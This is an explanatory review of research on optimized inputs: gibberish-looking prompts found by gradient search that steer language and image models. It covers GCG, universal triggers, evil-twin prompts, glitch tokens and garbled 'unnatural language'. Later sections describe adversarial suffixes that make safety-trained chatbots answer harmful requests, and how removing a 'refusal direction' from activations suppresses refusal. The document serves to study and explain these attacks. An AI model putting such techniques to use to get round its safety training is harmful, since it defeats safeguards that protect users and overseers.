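# Why Optimized Inputs That Look Meaningless to Humans Still Steer AI Models

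## What are optimized inputs, and what about them needs explaining?

An optimized input is text or an image that a search algorithm selected because it makes a machine-learning model behave in a chosen way. Many look like noise to people, yet they reliably produce the chosen behavior, which can be very specific. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, ran such a search on Pythia-6.9B, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters. One string they found begins "pulls proper Ryan SP 184 critics" and ends with two more fragments and an opening quotation mark. The model continues it with "The film is a mess, but it's a mess that's worth seeing."

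That output is a normal, grammatical sentence in a familiar genre. The model picked its most probable word at every step, so the same string yields the same sentence each time. The model also produces this exact sentence after an ordinary prompt that introduces a quotation from a named film critic. The input is puzzling because a person who saw the garbled string might guess from "critics" that a review was coming, but would have no idea what the review would say.

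### How a language model processes a string

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words, word fragments or symbols from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. The model looks up an embedding for each token, a vector of numbers adjusted during training, and from then on works only with vectors. So the visual impression of gibberish that stray brackets and mixed alphabets give a human reader has no direct counterpart inside the network.

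Nearly all current language models are transformers. In a transformer each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which starts out as the token's embedding. Every layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, weighted by how relevant the network computes each of them to be, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, write the update, for models that run the two parts side by side, as

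$$h_t^{(\ell)} = h_t^{(\ell-1)} + \mathrm{MHSA}^{(\ell)}\big(\gamma(h_t^{(\ell-1)})\big) + \mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell)}\big(\gamma(h_t^{(\ell-1)})\big)$$

Here $h_t^{(\ell)}$ is the activation at position $t$ after layer $\ell$, MHSA is attention, and $\gamma$ rescales the vector. The notation omits the earlier positions that attention uses. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It then picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

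What do these vectors encode? A common working assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, is that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of directions, one for each property, or feature, that the network keeps track of. In the notation of Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*:

$$h(x) \approx \sum_j a_j(x)\, v_j$$

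The vector $v_j$ is the direction for feature $j$, for example "this text is in French", and $a_j(x)$ is how strongly the input $x$ activates it. The evidence for this picture is good but not conclusive. When researchers shift an activation along such a direction, the output often changes as we would expect from the feature's label. This matters for optimized inputs because, if later layers respond to how far an activation lies along a direction, they will respond the same way whichever tokens put it there.

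### How the search works

Take the film sentence as the target. The search needs a score for any candidate string, and the natural one is how improbable the target is after that string:

$$\mathcal{L}(p) = -\log P(t_1,\dots,t_m \mid p_1,\dots,p_n)$$

The $p$'s are the tokens of the candidate (ten in the experiments of Rakotonirina and colleagues), and the $t$'s are the tokens of the target sentence. A lower value is better, and computing it takes one pass through the model.

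The brute-force way to improve a candidate would be to try every possible replacement at every position. With ten positions and Pythia's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, that means half a million passes for one step. Gradients offer a shortcut. Tokens are discrete but embeddings are not, so one can compute how the score would change if the embedding at some position moved slightly in any given direction. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, estimate the effect of replacing a token with embedding $e$ by one with embedding $e'$ as

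$$(e' - e)^{\top}\, \nabla_{e}\mathcal{L}$$

This is a dot product, which is quick enough to compute for the whole vocabulary. But it is a rough estimate, because the gradient describes the effect of small changes and replacing a token is a large one. The search therefore uses it only to shortlist tokens. The Pythia experiments used a variant of Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a widely used algorithm. Each round shortlisted 256 tokens per position, sampled 256 single-token swaps from the shortlists, ran the model on each, and kept the swap with the best score. The researchers allowed up to 50 rounds and discarded any string that did not produce the exact target.

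This procedure does not take readability into account. In *BayesPrompt*, Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026) use Bayes' rule to explain that the search maximizes $P(a \mid q)$, the probability of the answer given the question, and ignores $P(q)$, the probability that anyone would write such a question. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on factual questions and then searched for questions that lead to a given answer. For "Sebastian Vettel", the racing driver, plain GCG returned a jumble that includes "Batman Shots" and ends in "Trading driver", and the model answered with Vettel's name. Some runs failed (one string meant to produce "Roger Federer" produced "Lengulk"). GCG's strings had almost no fluency, but on the whole they made the target answer more probable than the human-written questions did.

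The same group then put the fluency term, $P(q)$, back. A sampling method that started from a readable question and used both terms produced "who won the world's best men's player award in 2018 tennis wikipedia page" for Federer, which is clumsy but clearly a question about tennis. The model's confidence in the answer was only slightly lower than after the human-written questions. GCG with the fluency term added still returned gibberish when it started from a random string.

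Optimized inputs are unreadable for a fairly mundane reason. A vocabulary of 128,256 tokens allows about $10^{51}$ strings of ten tokens, and hardly any of them are sentences. If effective strings are scattered at all widely through that space, a search that ignores readability will almost always find an unreadable one. This doesn't explain why effective strings would be scattered that way. It isn't obvious why strings that nobody would write, and that training never included, should have precise effects at all.

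### A short history

Researchers first saw this phenomenon in image models, before large language models existed. Christian Szegedy and colleagues had shown that a change too small to see could make a network label a photograph of a lion as a library. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) instead looked for images that people could not recognize as anything. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which mutates a population of images and keeps those that the classifier scores highest. On a network that reads handwritten digits, every run reached 99.99% confidence for every digit within 50 generations, with images that looked like static or abstract strokes. A larger network, trained on 1.3 million photographs, was harder to fool with static. Its median confidence was 21.59%, although images for 45 of the 1,000 classes passed 99%. Images built from regular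 patterns raised the median to 88.11%.

A person who knew the label for one of those patterned images could often see where it came from. The "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the evolutionary search needed to produce only the features that set a class apart, and could leave out the rest of the object. Some images also fooled a second network that was not used in the search. When the researchers retrained the digit network to put such images in a separate class, the search found new ones that fooled the retrained network, even after many rounds of retraining.

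In 2019, Wallace and colleagues searched for text inputs called universal triggers, which are short token sequences that change a model's prediction no matter what text follows them. Putting the three words "zoning tapping fiennes" before positive film reviews cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. The researchers had excluded words with an obvious sentiment from the search, because otherwise it could have just picked negative words.

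A year later, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) put the technique to constructive use in *AutoPrompt*, to find out what a model already knows. They gave RoBERTa, an early language model that fills in blanks, a film review followed by "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" and a blank, and took the word it filled in as a verdict on the film. With this nonsense prompt, RoBERTa classified 91.4% of test reviews correctly, against 85.2% with the hand-written "this movie was". For BERT, a smaller model of the same type, the gap was wider, 82.3% to 63.2%. Some of the gain may come from how the filled-in words were scored, because the method also chose automatically which words count as positive or negative, while the hand-written version relied on "fantastic" and "terrible".

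Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that searches of this kind also find suffixes that lead safety-trained chatbots to answer requests they would otherwise refuse, and that some of these suffixes transfer to commercial models. Much of the research on optimized text since then has been about safety.

### Three explanations

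The simplest proposal is that the model responds to content that people overlook. Garbled strings often contain recognizable scraps ("critics", "driver"), and language models are trained on plenty of typos, code and mixed-language text. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, found a string containing "of stars efect" that works much like a request to describe how stars form. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, defend the most general version of this view, using garbled passages that models can translate back into ordinary sentences.

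A second view is that the string moves activations along directions the model uses in ordinary processing, without meaning anything relevant. For example, a suffix might shift activations away from the refusal direction, on which a model's tendency to decline harmful requests partly depends. Every token moves activations along directions, including the word "stars", so this view differs from the content view only if the tokens responsible for the shift have no sensible connection to the property they affect.

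Saini, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, showed that optimized prompts can push a model's activations in a chosen direction. They computed a direction for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong, by subtracting the model's average activation on examples without the trait from its average on examples with it. Then they searched for eight-token prompts whose activations pointed the opposite way, without using the model's output to guide the search. These prompts lowered the measured rate of sycophancy from 79.24% to 49.90%, and those with the strongest effect were often fragmented, multilingual or incoherent.

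The remaining possible explanation is that optimized inputs exploit artifacts of how a network was built and trained. One such artifact is interference. Networks store more features than they have dimensions (superposition), so the directions representing them overlap, and activating one feature slightly activates others. This spillover stays small on ordinary inputs. Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that an attacker can make many small spillovers add up. Adversarial images look noisy, in their view, because the features the attacker uses have nothing in common except that they overlap with the target.

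Poorly trained tokens, also known as glitch tokens, are another artifact. Developers usually build the tokenizer separately from the model and on a smaller dataset, so some entries in the vocabulary hardly ever occur in the model's training text. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) attributes their erratic effects to the model having seen them too rarely to form stable embeddings. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) looked for tokens whose embeddings had stayed near their starting values during training or were close to those of tokens known to be unused. They then tested whether the model could be made to output these candidates. Typically, 0.1–1% of a vocabulary failed the test. Their comparison of two models that share a tokenizer illustrates the cause. GPT-NeoX 20B, whose tokenizer was built on the same data as the model, had 10 confirmed cases among 993 candidates.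 OLMo 7B, which was trained on different data, had 178 confirmed cases.

Melamed, McCabe and Huang found that optimized prompts tend to contain tokens that are rare in the training data. They suggest that poorly trained tokens may give the search a stronger signal, but this is a conjecture, and a rare token is not necessarily poorly trained.

The three views lead to different expectations about what should happen in experiments.

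| | Content | Directions | Artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Swapping a token** | Related words can stand in; a new meaning changes the output to match | Any token with the same push will do, whatever it means | Substitutes follow the quirks of one network, not meaning |
| **Activations** | The same features as for a readable paraphrase | A large shift along a few familiar directions, with little trace of related meaning | Many unrelated features weakly active at once, or embeddings that training barely touched |
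| **Transfer** | To any model able to read the content | To models in which the same tokens push a similar direction | To models that share the tokenizer's gaps or the arrangement of features |
| **Retraining** | Models can learn from such strings much as from ordinary text | Blocking known strings leaves the direction in place, so new strings turn up | Removing the artifact removes the inputs |

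Token swaps should separate content from the other explanations quite well, but they provide little evidence about whether a meaningless push acts along a single well-used direction or through many small overlaps. Transfer between networks is weaker evidence of real content than it appears, because interference may transfer too. Stevinson and colleagues argue that networks trained on similar data arrange their features in similar ways and so develop similar interference. Retraining results can also be ambiguous. Evolution kept fooling the digit network after it was retrained, which fits the directions view, but it fits the interference view equally well if retraining did nothing to reduce the overlap.

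Another difficulty is that the most direct demonstrations come from searches designed to find a particular kind of string. Duan and colleagues selected strings that models could translate back, and Saini and colleagues selected strings that moved a chosen direction. Both results prove that such strings exist, but they don't show what a search finds when it optimizes only for the output, as most searches do.

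The explanations are also compatible. Stevinson and colleagues call superposition sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability, and interference could well be how a meaningless token pushes activations along a familiar direction. One of the earliest triggers shows how closely the three explanations can be connected. Wallace and colleagues attacked models that classify whether one sentence follows from another, and found that adding "nobody" before the second sentence made one model label 99.43% of the true inferences as contradictions. The word's ordinary meaning, negation, is relevant to the task, but the model gives it too much weight because of a quirk in the dataset, where "nobody" is the word most strongly associated with the label "contradiction". The effect also has to pass through whatever activations the final layer uses to distinguish contradictions from valid inferences.

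## Does a language model read anything in an unreadable prompt?

One way to find out whether a garbled prompt carries content is to pair it with a readable prompt that does the same job. Melamed and colleagues call such pairs evil twins. They first had to define "the same job", because a chatbot can word its answer differently each time. They treat a prompt as something that fixes a probability for every possible response, and they measure the gap between two prompts with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

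$$d_{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{d \sim P(\cdot \mid p^*)}\big[\log P(d \mid p^*) - \log P(d \mid p)\big]$$

Here $p^*$ is the readable prompt, $p$ is the garbled one, and $d$ is a response the model gives to $p^*$. The divergence is how much log-probability those responses lose on average when the garbled prompt replaces the readable one. It is zero only if each response is equally probable under both prompts. The researchers sampled 100 responses to the readable prompt and used GCG to search for a string that makes those responses as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing an estimate of the divergence.

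One of their readable prompts was "Describe the star formation process." For Vicuna-7B, an open chat model built on Llama 2, the search found the string containing "of stars efect", with a divergence of 4.4. If the logarithms are natural, a typical response is about 80 times less probable after the garbled prompt than after the original. This difference accumulates over all the tokens of a response, so the average difference per token is much smaller. For comparison, the researchers showed GPT-4 the 100 responses and asked it to guess the prompt. Its guess, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", had a divergence of 16.3.

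By this measure, the gibberish is much closer to the original prompt than a sensible question is. This doesn't show that the gibberish is clearer to Vicuna, because the search was designed to minimize this score and GPT-4 wasn't trying to. KL divergence also depends on wording as well as subject matter, and an answer to "describe" may well open differently from an answer to "what leads to".

The starting point of the search matters too. The best twins came from searches that started with GPT-4's guess and altered it token by token. Across 100 prompts, these twins beat the original guess 92% of the time, compared with 54% for twins from searches that started with arbitrary tokens. One twin contains the phrase "data model for a driver on a car", which appears word for word in GPT-4's guess, so the search may have left it unchanged.

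Such leftovers probably help to explain why twins also work on other models. Melamed and colleagues gave 100 twins found on Vicuna to a range of chatbots and had GPT-4 rate how well each response answered the original prompt. Vicuna got the top rating for 71 of them, Gemini Pro for 75, GPT-4 for 62 and Claude 3 Haiku for 36. A chatbot that receives most of a request for a data model can fill in the rest. But leftovers can't fully explain the transfer, because on the Pythia models the searches started from arbitrary tokens, and twins found on larger models still worked well on smaller ones (twins found on smaller models worked less well on larger ones).

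Very few tokens in the twins were idle, including those that look like junk, so models don't seem to pick out only the recognizable words. When the researchers replaced each of the first six tokens in turn with a placeholder that stands for "unknown", this generally damaged the twins more than the readable prompts. The results of shuffling the tokens were less clear and depended on the model. On Pythia, shuffling disturbed the readable prompt more than its twin in essentially every pair, and on Microsoft's Phi-2 in 97% of them. On Vicuna the two were about equally sensitive, and on Mistral-7B the twins were usually more sensitive.

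### Taking a prompt apart

A placeholder is unusual in a prompt, though, and may itself do some damage. Rakotonirina and colleagues tried thousands of replacements instead. They used 208 ten-token strings, each of which makes Pythia-6.9B produce one exact continuation, and repeated the main experiments on five other models.

They started by deleting tokens one at a time as long as the model's continuation stayed the same. This shortened 73.2% of the strings, by 2.6 tokens on average. The film-review string from the previous section shrinks to "pulls Ryan critics embry" and an opening quotation mark, and the model still produces the whole sentence about the film. The extra tokens are probably there because the search always fills ten slots, even when fewer would be enough. Digits, punctuation, code fragments and the like made up 46.6% of the deleted tokens but only 24.1% of those that stayed,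 so some of what makes these strings look strange is padding.

On four of the other models, deletion shortened between 60% and 86% of the strings, but it shortened just 27% on OLMo-7B-Instruct, the only one of the six tuned to follow instructions. Chatbots are tuned this way too, so the padding result may not carry over to them very well, though this evidence comes from one model and 104 strings.

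Deleting a string's last token, or replacing it with any of 10,000 common tokens, nearly always ruined the continuation. This makes sense because the model predicts the next token from the vector at the final position. The researchers also checked how often neighbouring tokens occur together in the Pile, Pythia's training text. Most neighbouring pairs inside the strings never occur there, but the pair formed by the string's last token and the continuation's first token is about as common as pairs in ordinary text. So even a garbled string tends to end with a token that the continuation naturally follows. The film string, for example, ends with a quotation mark, and the continuation is something a critic might say.

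About three quarters of all the tokens that survived deletion have at least one substitute that leaves the continuation exactly the same. The average number of substitutes is 303 but the median is 15, so a minority of tokens can be swapped for a large number of others, while most have relatively few substitutes.

Keywords are tokens with few working substitutes, and those substitutes tend to be related in meaning: "Irish" can replace "Ireland", and "Iran" can replace "Tehran". The relation is often loose, as when "then" replaces "before". Fillers can be replaced by hundreds of unrelated tokens, but deleting one changes the output. Rakotonirina and colleagues suspect that a digit, for example, may be needed to indicate a quantity or date, regardless of which one. A filler might also keep the other tokens at the right distance from each other.

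If keywords carry content, then replacing one with a word of different meaning should change the output to match, and sometimes it does. Replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in one string turned "the largest city in Arizona" into the largest city in Canada. The researchers took the replacements that changed exactly one word of the continuation, about 3% of the total, and compared meanings using a standard set of word vectors. The new token was closer in meaning to the new output word than to the old one in 59% of these cases, compared with 48% for the token it replaced. The tendency is slight, and most replacements wreck the continuation.

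The order of the tokens in these strings also matters. The researchers measured the damage from shuffling with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many short word sequences two texts share. Shuffling all the tokens left a score of 0.03. Keeping the last token in place and shuffling the rest raised the score only to 0.06, although the researchers had expected shuffling the earlier tokens to do less damage. Some of those tokens may be parts of a word or short phrase that only works in one order. Among neighbouring pairs that occur in the Pile, 60.5% are in the more common of their two orders.

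Ordinary text behaves in much the same way, which is perhaps the most informative result. When Rakotonirina and colleagues put the human-written prompts through the same procedures, they could delete 61% of the tokens on average without changing the continuation, often leaving something like a telegram. The last token was again by far the most important, the same split into keywords and fillers appeared, and shuffling left a BLEU score of 0.02. The model seems not to have used most of the grammar in these prompts, so a search that drops the grammar loses less than a human reader would expect.

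To test whether people can see which tokens matter, the four authors labelled each token as important or not while looking at the continuation. Tokens they called important had a median of 2 substitutes, against 15 for the rest. All four gave the same label in 63.3% of a sample of cases, where coin flips would give 12.5%. This is decent evidence that the strings have some meaning that people can recognize, but the labellers were experts, and knowing the continuation makes it easier to explain why a token matters.

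### Which tokens the search picks

In their 2025 follow-up, Melamed and colleagues ran the evil-twins search on 17 open models of up to about 3 billion parameters. They also trained a small model on children's stories with a tokenizer whose tokens are whole words, which removes the confusion caused by word fragments. They gave each token an influence score, which is the KL divergence between the full prompt and the same prompt with that token removed:

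$$s_i = d_{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{-i})$$

A few tokens account for most of an unreadable prompt's effect. For the story model, one readable prompt was "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." Its unreadable twin begins "Bee Squeak Dickie paw" and ends with "dancers" and a full stop. The full stop has a score of 16.2, "Bee" has 2.8, and "dancers", in third place, has 0.7. The name "Tom" appears in both prompts. It scores 7.7 in the original but isn't in the top three in the twin, although a human reader would surely pick it out as the surviving piece of content. Familiar words in a garbled string can be there by accident or have little effect, and only an experiment can show whether they matter.

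Other pairs give more support to the content view. One request asks the model to "construct a web address" for a book website. In its twin on Pythia-1.4B, the search replaced "web address" with its technical synonym, "URL", which is the most influential token apart from the closing punctuation.

Across the models, most of the influential tokens are nouns and punctuation. The most influential token is most often punctuation, at least in models without chat training, and nouns dominate the lower ranks. Readable prompts follow the same pattern. The high rank of punctuation agrees with the last-token result, because prompts usually end in punctuation.

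The twins contain rarer tokens than ordinary text. Melamed and colleagues measured how evenly the tokens in a set of prompts are spread over the vocabulary, on a scale where 1 means that every token is equally frequent. For Pythia-1.4B, readable prompts scored 0.80, because a few words recur constantly in ordinary language, while the twins scored 0.93.

Most entries in any vocabulary are rare, so a search that ignores how common a token is will mostly pick rare ones. Finding rare tokens in an optimized prompt therefore doesn't by itself show that they have special power over the model. Nando Tezoh and colleagues apply the same reasoning to readability. To show that rarity itself helps, one would have to find that the search picks rarer tokens than a random draw from the vocabulary would.

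### Are glitch tokens responsible?

If some tokens have special power over a model, the best candidate explanation is that they were poorly trained. Glitch tokens are an example, and Melamed and colleagues suspect that the search tends to select them. Poor training could plausibly have this effect because, in many models, training adjusts a token's input embedding only when that token appears in the text, so the later layers never learn how to process the embedding of a token that never appears.

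There are too few glitch tokens to explain 208 working strings, especially since the strings contain tokens like "Ryan" and "critics". Land and Bartolo count a glitch token as confirmed if the model gives it a probability below 1% even in prompts designed to make it repeat that token. The Pythia model they tested, which is almost the same size as the one Rakotonirina and colleagues used, had 14 confirmed tokens in a vocabulary of about 50,000. Llama 2 7B had 20 out of 32,000. But under-training is a matter of degree, and a strict threshold misses tokens that appeared in training, but too rarely.

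The evil-twins researchers indirectly tested whether twins depend on glitch tokens. They ran the Llama tokenizer over a body of English text and banned every token that did not occur in it, about 15,000 of the 32,000. This should remove most glitch tokens, because the ones Land and Bartolo list for Llama 2 are mostly foreign words and code fragments. The resulting twins had fewer odd characters and were statistically no better or worse. The ban also removed thousands of well-trained tokens from other languages, so the experiment isn't clean, but twins that depended on glitch tokens should still have got worse.

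*Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (2024), however, reports that glitch tokens are among those that recur in strings optimized for Llama 2. A search apparently uses such tokens when they help, but it can succeed without them.

Newer models still have glitch tokens, but the number depends greatly on the definition. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) include any token that a model fails to repeat, spell or count the characters of. By that definition, 17% of the tokens in Llama 3.1 8B's vocabulary are glitch tokens, whereas Land and Bartolo had confirmed 556, or 0.4%, in the closely related Llama 3 8B. Miscounting the letters in a word is weak evidence that its embedding is untrained, so we can learn little about optimized inputs from the larger figure.

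Tang and colleagues replaced each faulty token with a sequence of ordinary tokens that spells the same text, and this fixed 85% of the failures across ten models. In one case, a model took "fortawesome", a single token, for a fort-building game, but correctly described an icon library when the name was written with a space. The repair shows that the fault lies in how the text is divided into tokens. The study did not cover optimized prompts. A direct test for those would be to ban only the confirmed glitch tokens and run the search again. The closest test in these studies is the search with an English-only vocabulary.

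### Garbled text that carries a whole sentence

Duan and colleagues go furthest in claiming that unreadable prompts have content, because they looked for strings that keep the full meaning of a sentence. Their search starts with the sentence's words in random order, with exclamation marks scattered among them. It then swaps tokens to make two models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, as likely as possible to translate the string back into the original sentence.

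One original prompt reads "Carly collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14 arms." The garbled version includes "algebra dinner!", fragments of code and a German word, but it also keeps all three numbers and the words "starfish", "seastar", "each" and "arms". To add up the arms, a model has to match the 5 with the starfish and the 14 with the seastar, even though the words and numbers are out of order.

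The researchers gave models garbled passages followed by ordinary questions. One set of passages was about invented companies and people, so that models could not answer from memory. The other consisted of 100 fairly easy arithmetic problems. These are the average scores of five models that took no part in the search:

| Passage | Invented facts | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.98 | 0.88 |
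| Garbled text from the search | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Shuffled words with added symbols | 0.54 | 0.27 |

The invented facts are a weak test. One question asks which company launched a new sustainable packaging initiative, and the passage contains little except that information and the company's name, so a model can answer by picking the name out of the garbled text. Duan and colleagues added the arithmetic because they saw this problem.

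The arithmetic result is harder to dismiss. The search starts from the same kind of shuffled text, so the rise from 0.27 to 0.54 comes from what the search changed. Presumably it added hints about which words belong together. The gain also extends beyond the two models used in the search, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. They answered 42% and 20% of the garbled problems, while Llama-3-70B answered 75% and GPT-4o 53%. Stronger models are better at arithmetic in general, but if the strings worked through quirks of Mistral and Vicuna, we would expect a much bigger drop on other models.

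The strings carry content that many models can use, but they look more like English under heavy noise than a hidden code. The paper's term "unnatural language" suggests such a code, and there isn't much evidence for one. By design, the strings keep many of the original words. When Duan and colleagues excluded those words from both the starting point and the search, results became "significantly sub-optimal". A patient person who had the question could probably solve the starfish problem too.

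The researchers tried to rule out the idea that keywords alone are enough. They kept only the most influential 30%, 50% or 70% of the tokens in each ordinary problem. With 70% kept, four models scored between 0.12 and 0.25, against 0.41 to 0.75 for the garbled text. But the comparison is unfair because dropping tokens also drops facts. The shortened starfish problem, for example, is missing the number 14, so it can't be solved.

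#### Learning from garbled instructions

If garbled strings carry meaning, a model should be able to learn from them. Duan and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of instructions and answers, replaced only the instructions with garbled versions, and trained three models on the result. With GPT-4o as the judge, these models' answers won between 47% and 52% of the time against those of models trained on readable instructions, so the two groups were about equal.

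Parity like this is only impressive if the instructions matter, and sometimes they don't. The answers alone can teach a model what a helpful reply looks like. The researchers therefore trained further models with random tokens in place of the instructions, or with nothing at all, and tested every version on a collection of benchmarks:

| Instructions used in training | Llama-3-8B, multiple choice | Llama-3-8B, free-form | Llama-3-70B, multiple choice | Llama-3-70B, free-form |
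|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | 0.545 | 0.583 | 0.721 | 0.809 |
| Garbled | 0.552 | 0.554 | 0.707 | 0.799 |
| Random tokens | 0.563 | 0.445 | 0.635 | 0.631 |
| None | 0.579 | 0.467 | 0.611 | 0.662 |

On multiple-choice questions, Llama-3-8B scored highest after training with no instructions at all, and random tokens beat readable text, so those scores can't show whether the model understood the garbled instructions. The free-form results are much better evidence. So are the 70B model's results on both question types, where garbled instructions scored nearly as well as readable ones and the controls scored much lower. The evidence from a third model, Gemma-2-9B, is intermediate. On free-form questions, it scored 0.603 after garbled instructions and 0.592 after none.

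In another experiment, Duan and colleagues trained models on garbled arithmetic problems and tested them on new garbled problems. Average accuracy was 32%, compared with 21% after training on the readable versions and 12% after training on random tokens. The garbled strings must have something in common that a model can learn, though the models could simply have learned to ignore brackets and stray code. The researchers add that training on garbled arithmetic did not match training on readable arithmetic.

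#### How a model might recover the sentence

Duan and colleagues propose that a model first picks out the useful words and then works out how they fit together. To test the first step, they removed each token in turn and measured how much the last-layer activation at the end of the input changed. Removing a token from the original sentence usually changed it more than removing a token of the added junk. This fits the findings on keywords, and is what we would expect if the model treats most of the junk as noise.

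The evidence for the second step is weaker. As the model processed more of the question, its activations for the garbled input became more similar to those for the readable input, and the researchers take this as a sign that the model is reorganizing the words. But in models of this type, later tokens cannot change the activations at earlier positions, so the growing similarity must come at least partly from the question's tokens, which are identical in both inputs.

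They also translated activations from the middle layers into tokens, using the model's own output layer. One string contains the words "sold Brandon He" in that order, and its translation includes "He sold". This is suggestive, but the evidence is a few selected examples, and a language model might produce "He sold" from those words anyway.

### Which outputs a search can reach

Most searches select strings for producing a particular output, not for meaning. Cherepanova and Zou (2024) call such strings LM Babel. In *Talking Nonsense*, they searched for 20-token prompts that lead Llama 2 and Vicuna chat models to produce given sentences, and found that some sentences are much easier to elicit than others.

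For Vicuna-7B, the search succeeded with 66% of opening sentences from Wikipedia articles, 40% of news headlines and 35% of opening sentences from corporate emails. The success rate was much higher for short targets, at 91% for those of up to ten tokens and under 20% for those of more than 22. For strings of random tokens it was below 3%, so a search can't make a model output just any text.

The pattern suggests that the model supplies much of the output itself. Once a sentence about a footballer or a street has begun, its later words are fairly predictable from the earlier ones, so the prompt only has to start the sentence and specify the details. Earlier random tokens don't help predict later ones, so the prompt would have to specify every one of them. A ten-token string that produces a whole film review doesn't need to contain the review if the model assigns it quite a high probability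 given the genre and the opening.

A related experiment supports the same conclusion. Other researchers had fine-tuned a version of Llama 2 to forget the Harry Potter books, which made sentences about them less probable. Cherepanova and Zou searched for prompts that would make this model produce facts from the books and succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 66% on the original model. They also had less success on datasets whose text the model rated as less probable. This pattern was not clear for individual sentences, so plausibility can't be the only factor.

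These prompts rarely copy their target. On average, about 2 of the 20 tokens also appear in the target sentence, and prompts with more shared tokens did not succeed significantly more often. But prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contain "wiki" or "Wikipedia", although those words never appear in the targets, and prompts for headlines sometimes contain "news" or "title". Such tokens seem to indicate what kind of text the model should produce, much as "critics" does in the film string. The prompt for "Hennepin Avenue is a major street in Minneapolis" includes "wiki", "Road" and "Minnesota".

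Even some failures look like misreadings. One target described *Moskva* as the second and final studio album by the Russian pop group Glukoza. The prompt the search found contains "Mosk", "Russian" and "Studio", and Vicuna replied with the same description but attributed the album to a different Russian band. It got the topic, the type of sentence and most of the wording right, and guessed the missing detail.

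These prompts are also fragile. Removing or replacing one randomly chosen token broke more than 70% of them. This fits quite well with Rakotonirina and colleagues' finding that most of their strings could be shortened. If about two tokens in ten are dispensable, deleting one at random will break a string roughly 80% of the time. Stripping the punctuation from prompts for Llama 2 broke 97% of them, as we would expect if punctuation is often among the most influential tokens.

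How strongly a prompt affects a model's output is a poor guide to how much of the prompt the model understood. Cherepanova and Zou compared their successful gibberish prompts with the plain request "Repeat this sentence", followed by the target. On Llama 2, the gibberish made the target more probable than the request did, even though the request was clear and contained the whole target. On Vicuna, the request worked better. A chat model may understand a request and still open its reply with some other phrase, which lowers the probability of the exact target.

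Readable prompts can also have effects that have little to do with their subject. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for ordinary English instructions that improve a model's test scores without mentioning the task. A language model wrote candidates about tone, ritual or persona, and a filter rejected any that contained words such as "calculate" or "diagnosis". The search then kept and varied the candidates that scored best. On Qwen3.5-27B, the winning prompts averaged 73.2% over seven benchmarks, compared with 60.1% for the best of seven standard prompting methods and 68.0% for a tool that writes task-specific prompts. On three smaller models, the irrelevant prompts were only about as good as the best alternative.

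Calling these prompts irrelevant is a slight exaggeration. An instruction to adopt a solemn persona might lead a model to work more carefully, and in a related experiment meant to make models choose the first answer option, the researchers had the prompts evoke themes of coming first. But the prompt doesn't have to describe the task in either case. The nonsense prompt that AutoPrompt found for film reviews could owe its high accuracy to the words "atmosphere" and "dialogue", which suit the subject, or to an effect on how the model answers that has nothing to do with films. Its accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which, and swapping those words for others would be a better test.

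## Do unreadable suffixes work by suppressing the refusal direction?

The optimized inputs in the previous section had to specify an output. A suffix added to a harmful request only has to stop the model from refusing, because the request already determines what the answer should be about. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues proposed that one such suffix does this by lowering the model's activations along the refusal direction, which largely controls whether the model refuses.

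### Finding the direction

Arditi and colleagues ran chat models on harmful and harmless requests and recorded the activations at the tokens just before the reply. These tokens belong to a fixed template that marks the end of the user's turn. They are the same for every request, so any difference between their activations must come from the request. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

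$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harm}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harm}}} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{safe}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{safe}}} h(x)$$

This yields one candidate direction for every layer and template position. The researchers kept the candidate that controlled refusal best on a separate set of requests, then ran two causal tests on it.

One test removes the direction. If $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length 1, then $\hat r^{\top} h$ measures how far an activation lies along the direction, and subtracting that much of $\hat r$ brings it to zero:

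$$h' = h - \hat r\,(\hat r^{\top} h)$$

The researchers did this at every layer and token position while the model processed harmful requests. The other test adds the direction to the activations of harmless requests, at a single layer:

$$h' = h + r$$

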